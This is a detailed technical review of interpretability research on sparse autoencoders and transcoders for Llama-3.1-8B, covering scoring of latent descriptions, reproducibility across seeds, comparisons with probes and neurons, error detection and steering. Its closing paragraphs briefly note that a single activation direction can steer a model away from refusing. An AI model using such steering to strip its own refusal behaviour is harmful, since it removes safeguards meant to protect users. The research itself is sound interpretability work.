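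The pipeline runs ten million tokens of RedPajama v2 through the model and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it then shows 40 of these places to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model from the same family, as 32-token excerpts that mark the active tokens and note how strongly the latent responded. The larger model writes a short description of the latent. For one that was active on "return", "circle back" and "retreat", the description was words for movement or change that often indicate a return.

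The last step tests the description on new examples, which a language model has to sort using the description alone. There are two main versions of the test:

- In detection, the model reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether they are the tokens on which the latent is active.

For each latent, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that do not. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

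Fuzzing and detection catch different faults. One latent in a Gemma dictionary had the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could recognise a marked "is" as the right kind of word. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb and the description does not mention the contexts in which the latent activates.

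Paulo and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement by having people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation. Simulation is an older test that takes more compute, in which a model predicts the activation on every token. With only 81 descriptions, the differences among the three could be chance, but all three clearly correlate with the human ratings.

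The table gives median scores for Llama-3.1-8B and two baselines. The baselines also appear in the results for Gemma 2 9B, so Paulo and colleagues probably measured them on that model.

| What the descriptions are for | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| A latent, but with a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of an untrained TopK dictionary | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| MLP neurons, counting only the 32 most active per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
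| 64x dictionaries on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 64x dictionaries on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |

A description that scores 0.8 does much better than guessing but can still be poor at finding a rare latent in ordinary text. Latent 11,750 of L10R-8x, which detects "each" and "every", is active on 0.035% of tokens, so about 1% of 32-token passages activate it. Suppose a description correctly classifies 80% of the passages that activate such a latent and 80% of those that do not. In ordinary text it would flag 0.8% of all passages correctly and 19.8% wrongly, so only about one in 26 flagged passages would activate the latent.

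Random passages are also an easy test for overly broad descriptions. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random passages rarely contain "stop", so the scoring model would seldom wrongly predict an activation. A harder test would use passages that activate similar latents.

A latent can have a low score and still be interpretable, because some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6.

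### What it costs

Describing latents with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $200 per million. Scoring costs far more. Paulo and colleagues' estimate assumes 100 passages per latent, given to the scoring model five at a time, with the same instructions and sample answers repeated in each prompt. For fuzzing, that comes to about 19,600 tokens per latent and $6,760 per million latents. The scores above used 200 passages per latent, which would cost about twice as much. The table applies the description rate and the 100-passage scoring rate to one of EleutherAI's 64x dictionaries and to all of Llama Scope.

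| Step | One dictionary of 262,144 latents | All 21 million latents of Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | $52 | $4,200 |
| Detection | $1,500 | $123,000 |
| Fuzzing | $1,800 | $142,000 |
| Simulation, cheaper version | $9,400 | $755,000 |

A university group could therefore afford to describe every latent in Llama Scope but probably not to test every description. Testing a sample of 1,000 latents from each of the 256 dictionaries by fuzzing would cost only about $1,700. That sample would be large enough to compare layers and sites, but most of the descriptions users look up would remain untested.

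### What the scores miss

The examples shown to the describing model can greatly change its description of a latent. For one Gemma latent, the strongest activations led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Examples from the whole range of activations added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.95. For another latent, the strongest examples had a clear pattern about food and leftovers, and the description scored 0.89, while the wider selection led to a vague description that scored 0.57. Overall, the wider selection did slightly better, with a median score of 0.77 against 0.73. Llama Scope's reliance on top activations therefore probably matters little for the 10% average but a lot for some individual latents.

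Averaging over latents can also mislead, because it counts every latent equally although some contribute much more than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on a token. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some dictionaries more than 30%. The dominant latents were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-copies of one another. Suppose 10 of a dictionary's 100 latents are uninterpretable, and those 10 are active five times as often as the others at the same strength. They would supply 36% of all activation (50 out of 140), so a researcher reading the latents active on a token would see uninterpretable ones far more than 10% of the time.

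A more basic problem is that a latent can be easy to describe without telling us anything about what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on untrained copies with random weights. The fuzzing scores for trained and random models were often similar. Their curves overlapped for Pythia-6.9B, while the gap was wider for the smallest models. A control that replaced every token's usual starting vector with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test itself was working.

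The interpretable structure may come from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, which a dictionary can pick out. Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how many different tokens each latent responds to. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract features.

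*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a similar test to the dictionary instead of the language model. It compared ordinary dictionaries with ones in which some components stayed frozen at random values during training. Several of the partly frozen dictionaries matched the fully trained ones on interpretability. When the encoder was frozen, random directions determined when each latent was active, yet about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

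The score of 0.55 that Paulo and colleagues reported was for a dictionary that was entirely random, which may be why it seems to conflict with these results. The frozen dictionaries still had some trainable parts, and Heap and colleagues fully trained their dictionaries, though on random models. Together, the experiments suggest that interpretation scores can be used to detect a completely untrained dictionary, but that a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary's latents match features the language model uses. Llama Scope has no such control, although a group could build one by training a few dictionaries on a copy of Llama with random weights.

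### What wider dictionaries add

In a wider dictionary, several specific latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. OpenMOSS looked for feature splitting by comparing the decoder directions of its 8x and 32x dictionaries, since latents with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. One of its examples is a cluster of latents about threats to humanity.

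If a wider dictionary only split existing features, it would be more detailed but cover nothing new. OpenMOSS argues that extra width also adds new features, but its evidence is the Brexit latent mentioned earlier, and one example can't show how many of the other 131,071 latents in that dictionary are new.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a systematic test called stitching, which adds latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one trained on the same activations and checks whether the reconstruction improves. The decoder offsets are averaged in proportion to the number of latents from each dictionary. The error falls if an added latent carries information that the narrow dictionary lacks. If the latent repeats information already there, the error rises because the reconstruction counts that information twice,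 so the latent has to replace its counterpart instead.

Wide dictionaries contained latents of both kinds in GPT-2 small, where dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, and in Gemma 2 2B. The same procedure would work on Llama Scope because its 8x and 32x dictionaries cover the same sites. It would replace the Brexit anecdote with a count.

Even that count would not show whether the 8x dictionary lacks a Brexit latent because it is too narrow or because its training run happened not to produce one.

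### Two runs on the same data

The random seed determines a dictionary's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 of one run could correspond to latent 20,000 of another. Paulo and Belrose pair them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They measure similarity by the cosine between two latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose one run has latents A and B, another has P and Q, and the cosines are as follows.

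| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.87 | 0 |

The algorithm pairs A with Q and B with P, for a total of 1.69. Pairing A with its nearest neighbour, P, would leave B with Q, for a total of 0.91.

Paulo and Belrose match latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, pairs on which the matchings agreed had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the other pairs.

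Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.7 cannot plausibly arise by chance. But a latent can pass the 0.7 threshold while pointing about 45 degrees away from its partner, with only about half of its squared length along the partner's direction.

Two dictionary training runs on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, the runs shared 42%. Comparing more runs turned up more matches, but slowly. With nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents in any one run still had no match in the other eight.

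Several training choices changed the overlap in Pythia:

- Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents.
- Larger values of K also reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.

In GPT-2, ReLU and Gated dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that most latents shared by two transcoder runs are neuron features, which nearly copy single MLP neurons.

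Many unshared latents had high detection scores, though shared latents scored higher on average. One unshared Pythia latent tracked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.87. Its assigned match in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to something else. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no such feature. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the model's features.

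OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on far less text than EleutherAI used for its dictionaries, and a dictionary can reconstruct activations well before its latents are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched those in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. EleutherAI's longer runs should therefore make its latents more reproducible, although its larger width and K have the opposite effect.

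### How serious is the disagreement?

The measure of agreement affects how bad the result looks. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) average the cosines of all matched decoder directions and get about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language model activations. They conclude that consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. The share of matched latents could still be much lower than 0.80. If half the latents had a cosine of 1 with their partners and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

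Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. If no two different combinations of K latents produce the same vector, and the dictionary perfectly reconstructs a rich enough set of examples, then the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its latents. They tested this on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time. TopK recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU dictionary.

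Llama Scope is far from meeting those conditions. Its dictionaries leave a substantial part of each activation vector unexplained, and nobody knows the true number of features or how many are active at once. The theorem also assumes a set of examples that, for 32,768 latents and a K of 50, would contain more than $10^{320}$ vectors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. On real language models, Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking of the two methods, with TopK less stable than ReLU.

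Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a different reply. They accept that many latents do not recur but argue that the space these latents cover often does. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose four latents in one run point along four perpendicular axes, and the latents of a second run point along

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

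Every latent in the second run has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every latent in the first, so none would count as shared. However, both sets span exactly the same four-dimensional subspace.

To look for this in a real model, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a K of 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with its own was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable.

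The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the full width, against about 80%. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as their own. This is what one would expect if different runs divide up the same subspace differently.

An experiment on artificial data showed that the mechanism can produce instability by itself. The data had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Across seeds, the dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

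They also found that unstable latents matter less. To compensate for unstable latents being active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. The descriptions also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

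The table shows how the training method changed stability in GPT-2. Its explained variance values use the centred formula, so they are not comparable with OpenMOSS's.

| Method | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
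| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

The third row is closest to Llama Scope's K of 50. The last row does not apply to OpenMOSS's dictionaries even after their conversion to JumpReLU, because the conversion does not change the directions learned under TopK.

The TopK rows also complicate the case for a larger K, because runs in GPT-2 agreed less as K rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that 50 active latents are too few for a dictionary to learn the right directions, in which case one might expect runs to agree more as K rises towards its correct value. But the GPT-2 experiment stopped at 80, well short of the 200 or so that worked best in their models, so it does not settle the matter.

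With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues got better results by combining runs. They collected the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. Pooling four runs was enough to favour recurring latents strongly, but four runs of the whole Llama Scope suite would mean training 1,024 dictionaries.

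Their experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia, and their detailed evidence about subspaces comes from GPT-2. Llama-3.1-8B is much larger, and its dictionaries are wider. The runs with 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B could therefore still share a subspace, or there could be real differences in what they found.

Stability across seeds can also distinguish a trained model from a random one when interpretation scores can't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high detection scores, but the share that recurred across seeds fell sharply.

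## Do the dictionaries reveal more than simpler methods do?

A latent that is readable and reappears in every training run can still be of little use if an ordinary classifier or the model's own neurons would have shown the same thing with less work. Several groups have compared dictionaries with these simpler methods on Llama models, often using Llama Scope. The simpler methods have been at least as good at detecting concepts. Dictionaries look better at tracing and correcting computations, but the baselines for those tasks are weaker.

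### Detecting concepts with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations and predicts some property of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used probes to test SAEs on a practical task. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a named athlete plays basketball.

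An ordinary probe is a logistic regression fitted to the activation vector at the last token of each text. On Llama-3.1-8B, it learns one weight for each of the vector's 4,096 numbers. An SAE probe first passes the vector through a dictionary's encoder, then fits the regression to only the k latents whose average activation differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples, with k usually 16 or 128. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

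SAE probes should have an advantage when examples are scarce. An ordinary probe must then fit thousands of weights to a few texts, while an SAE probe selects from latents that may already represent the right concept.

With 113 tasks, SAE probes will beat ordinary methods on some by luck, and a researcher who picks out those tasks after seeing the test scores will overrate the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with their "quiver of arrows" procedure. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then measured that method on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the five. The difference in test AUC is what a practitioner would gain from having the dictionary.

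On Google's Gemma 2 9B, where they ran most of the experiments, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. They then tested harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and up to half of the training labels flipped at random. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions.

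Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B with a 32x Llama Scope dictionary at layer 16, where ordinary probes worked best. On a few tasks, SAE probes did better than they ever had on Gemma, but they were not significantly better on average, and they did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The test may understate what a dictionary can do for Llama, because Llama Scope's L0 is only about 50. On Gemma, dictionaries with more active latents made better probes, so the main experiments used the largest L0 available.

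The result occurs because the encoder computes its latents from the same 4,096 numbers that the ordinary probe uses, so the dictionary cannot add information. It can make the information easier to find, but it loses whatever part of the vector it fails to reconstruct.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline can make a dictionary look useful. On 60 of the tasks, they gave SAE probes access to every token by taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. The share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave ordinary probes access to every token too, through a learned weighted average.

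A readable latent can also track something narrower than its description suggests. One Gemma latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences. On French translations of those sentences, its AUC was 0.64, and it never activated on the French phrase.

Dictionaries did offer some convenience. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that seemed to separate the two responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then noticed that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, a flaw in the data unrelated to authorship. They made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by looking at the tokens on which it scored highest, but Neuronpedia has already collected such examples for many dictionaries.

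Probing scores are also poor evidence that training found the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random dictionaries scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when probes were given five latents.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A transcoder can be compared more directly with the MLP it replaces. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, an October 2026 study of 13 publicly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Piotrowski had helped train some of those for Llama 3.2 1B.

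They start from how a neuron works in these models. Each of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B MLP layer reads its input $x$ along two directions, called gate and up, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \quad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron therefore activates strongly only when $g$ is positive, and its activation then has the same sign as $u$.

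Suppose the gate direction is (1, 0) and the up direction is (0, 1). The activation is about 8.6 for the input (3, 3), −8.6 for (3, −3), and only −0.4 for (−3, 3). So the neuron responds strongly in two directions, with a positive activation along (1, 1), which is $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and a negative activation along (1, −1), which is the negative of $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the sum and the difference the neuron's effective encoders. The neuron's output direction is the decoder, which is added when the activation is positive and subtracted when it is negative.

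Splitting every MLP neuron into a positive and a negative unit gives 28,672 units in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, almost as many as the 32,768 latents of an 8x transcoder. Keeping only the 50 or so strongest units on each token turns the MLP into a kind of TopK transcoder that needs no additional training.

A neuron feature is a transcoder latent that nearly copies one of these units. Its encoder must have a high cosine similarity with one of a neuron's effective encoders, and its decoder must have a high cosine similarity with the same neuron's output direction. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the measurement. Such a match cannot be chance, because the closest of 28,672 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with a given direction.

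The table gives the results for the Llama transcoders at a threshold of 0.6, measured about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Transcoder | Latents per layer | Latents that are neuron features | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, 8x | 32,768 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama Scope, 32x | 131,072 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 32,768 | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoder | 131,072 | 11.7% | 54.8% |

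Neuron features are active more often than other latents, so in every row they make up a larger share of activations than of latents. A researcher who reads the latents active on a token in Llama Scope's transcoders will mostly see neuron features. The wider dictionary has about 98,000 more latents than the narrower one but only about 8,000 more neuron features.

The percentages depend on the threshold and the layer. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features account for 31% of the latents in Llama Scope's 8x transcoders and 34% of the activations, averaged over the second half of the model. In the first half, the figures are 26% and 24%. Neuron features therefore account for "most activations" in the 8x and 32x transcoders at one late layer under the looser definition, but about a third is a safer figure for the later layers as a whole.

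### What the other latents represent

Transcoders would still be worthwhile if the remaining latents captured real structure that is spread over many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for this in three ways, mainly on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

One study compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The cosine similarity between their Jacobians, the matrices that describe these responses, was about 0.3. The similarity was also about 0.3 using only the transcoder's neuron features, and about 0.05 using only its other latents.

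They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in random seed. With 32,768 latents, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 units obtained by splitting the layer's neurons by sign. Similarly, 76% of the latents that recurred across a pair of MLP-output SAEs were neuron features. This may help explain why two runs on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents.

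Finally, they compared trained encoders with their random starting values. In TopK transcoders, neuron features kept almost none of their starting directions. The other latents still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs, which suggests that what they detect depends heavily on those random values.

Llama Scope also uses TopK, so the same concern applies to its transcoders, but these three tests did not include them. The conclusion is weaker for JumpReLU training. At 262,000 latents, a JumpReLU transcoder had about 67,000 latents that recurred across seeds but only 13,000 neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the rest are.

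### Neurons against transcoders as detectors

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 probing tasks on neurons and transcoder latents. When a probe could read only one unit, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUC of 0.856, against 0.845 for transcoder latents. This lead was small (0.011 ± 0.007), but splitting the neurons by sign widened it, as the table shows.

| What the probe reads | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units |
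|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, split by sign | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| Llama Scope 8x transcoder | 0.843 | 0.888 | 0.911 |
| Llama Scope 32x transcoder | 0.839 | 0.886 | 0.910 |

With one unit, split neurons beat the 8x transcoder by more than 0.005 on 79 tasks and lost by more than 0.005 on 15. The wider transcoder did no better than the narrower one. Every figure uses the layer that scored highest on the test data for each task, so all the figures are somewhat too high, but the same procedure was used for split neurons and transcoders.

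Neurons can also support circuit analysis. Besides subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues traced how a model answers questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

### Addition at layer 18

Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B allows a closer comparison, because researchers already knew which neurons do much of the computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. They located a 16-dimensional subspace of the layer's output that carries the result, then selected every neuron with more than 0.4 of its output direction inside that subspace. The neurons respond to numbers periodically, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100.

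When Feucht and colleagues switched off all but 28 neurons in one of the model's MLPs, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. Most of the neurons the model uses for adding months, weekdays and hours were among those 28.

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to the latents of Llama Scope's layer 18 transcoders and found 48 latents at 8x and 87 at 32x. Of those 87, 63 had a decoder that closely matched one of the 28 neurons (cosine similarity above 0.7). The researchers then subtracted different groups of latents from the MLP's output and measured accuracy on addition.

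| Removed from the layer 18 MLP | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matching latents | 75.2% |
| The 24 other latents | No noticeable change |

They conclude that the 63 latents do the addition and that the other 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. The first claim is well supported, because the 63 latents had activation patterns much like those of their neurons across all sums of two numbers from 1 to 99. The second fits the table less well. Removing the 24 latents alone had no effect, but removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may carry a partial duplicate of the signal that matters only when the main copy is gone.

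The transcoder led to the same addition mechanism as the neurons but did not simplify it; it split 28 units into 87.

### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately than its strongest neurons alone, which give a poor copy. Shabalin and Piotrowski improved the neurons' reconstruction by training a linear correction on top. The corrected neurons still had higher reconstruction error than transcoders, but they disturbed the language model's predictions less. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this to mean that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was optimised partly for the model's predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct.

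Transcoders also capture very specific concepts better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", on Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the single best unit and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with Google's transcoders, and almost never with neurons. Probes that used several neurons still had a high AUC, so a probe can score well even when no single unit stands for the concept.

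This advantage may not extend to Llama Scope. On Qwen3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the same check for only 2.6% of pairs, while one trained with an extra objective that favours general latents passed for 21.7%. The training method seems to matter a great deal, and the study did not run the check on Llama.

The last advantage appears when weaker activations are included. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model examples from two units and asked which unit a new example belonged to. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder latents when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they came from the whole range, as one would expect if a neuron responds strongly to one subject and weakly to several others.

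In one example from Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder's latents were more specific than the model's neurons. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "Ted". The transcoder had latents that combined these neurons and responded only to "red".

The study covers only base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text. It tests how closely transcoders match the MLP's response to small changes in input, but not to large ones. It relies on automated measures of interpretability, with no systematic human evaluation, and looks only at strong neuron activations, although weak ones may carry information. It barely examines residual-stream dictionaries, the most used part of Llama Scope, because the residual stream has no neurons to copy.

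### Checking a chain of thought

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2026) used transcoders to try to detect mistakes in the step-by-step solutions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes for maths and logic problems. Ordinary probes performed badly on this task.

They trained their own transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP layers, with 131,072 latents and a K of 128, on 10 billion tokens of RedPajama v2. The recipe resembles EleutherAI's, with decoder directions of length 1 and an extra loss term for dead latents. They put the transcoders in place of the MLPs and checked each reasoning step as follows:

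1. Build an attribution graph at the last token of the step. Its nodes are input tokens, active latents and possible next tokens, and its edges show how strongly each node influences another.
2. Remove the less influential nodes and edges, keeping about 80% of the total influence on the output.
3. Summarise the graph in a fixed list of numbers, such as how many latents are active in each layer, how strong they are and how densely the nodes connect.
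4. Give these numbers to a classifier, which predicts whether the step is wrong.

This method was compared with ten baselines, including the model's confidence in its next token and probes trained on its hidden states. The scores are AUCs on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | Best baseline | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 |
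| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 |

The gains are large, but a detector with an AUC of 92.5 is still far from reliable when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it also has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps there would be about 120 errors. The detector would catch 114 of them and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

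The classifier also learned task-specific patterns. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on the word problems, below the best baseline. Training on all three tasks restored most of its performance, with scores of 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on the word problems.

Two things make it hard to say how much of the gain comes from the transcoders. First, the probes on hidden states scored only about 54 on arithmetic, close to guessing, so a better-designed probe might close part of the gap, as happened in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. Second, the evaluation didn't include graphs built from the MLP's neurons, which the later neuron studies suggest would be a strong baseline. The classifier ignores what the latents mean and uses only counts, strengths and connections, which a graph of neurons also has.

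The labels are another source of uncertainty. For logic and arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a larger Llama model and a program agreed on it, but for the word problems they relied on the larger model alone.

The meaning of the latents did matter in a smaller experiment. On the problem 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The graph for that step contained a very active latent in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and went on to the correct answer, 147. In another case, they fixed an error by strengthening a latent that was too weak. These are single examples, and Zhao and colleagues call the method too resource-intensive for practical use as a checker. But the examples do show researchers naming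 the cause of a detected error and correcting it, which a probe's score alone would not let them do.

### Steering the model

Setting a latent to zero is one kind of intervention, but steering usually means amplifying a latent while the model generates text. The difficulty is choosing which of the tens of thousands of latents in each layer to amplify.

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) use correlation to choose which latents to amplify. They record which latents are active while the model answers questions, find those most active when the answers are right, and keep the ones that improve results when amplified. On Llama-3.1-8B they searched all 32 of Llama Scope's 8x residual-stream dictionaries, about a million latents in total. They also tested the method on Gemma 2 2B.

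Across the two models, they report gains of 3.3% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using 4,000 samples, and 27.1% on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, using 108 samples. Fine-tuning, their baseline, reached similar accuracy but turned more correct answers into wrong ones. On multiple-choice tests, many of the latents they selected relate to structured output, so part of the improvement may come from answering in the expected format rather than from greater knowledge.

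*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reuses 16 of the Llama latents that Cho and colleagues published for a harder version of MMLU. Each latent comes from a different layer between 12 and 30, and the paper tests 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations. It compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, which removes most of the effect of formatting.

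*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which steers with a 32x Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15, notes that the dictionary's decoder directions differ in length, unlike those of Google's Gemma Scope. The same coefficient can therefore produce steering of different strengths, so a paper has to report the decoder direction's length along with the coefficient for others to reuse its result. The lengths presumably differ because the files were used without the conversion to length 1 that OpenMOSS describes.

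For refusals, a simple method already works well. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in the activations is enough to steer a model towards or away from refusing, as *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. Finding this direction does not require a dictionary. SAE latents can help explain what in a request sets off a refusal, because later work traced latents in earlier layers that activate the direction.

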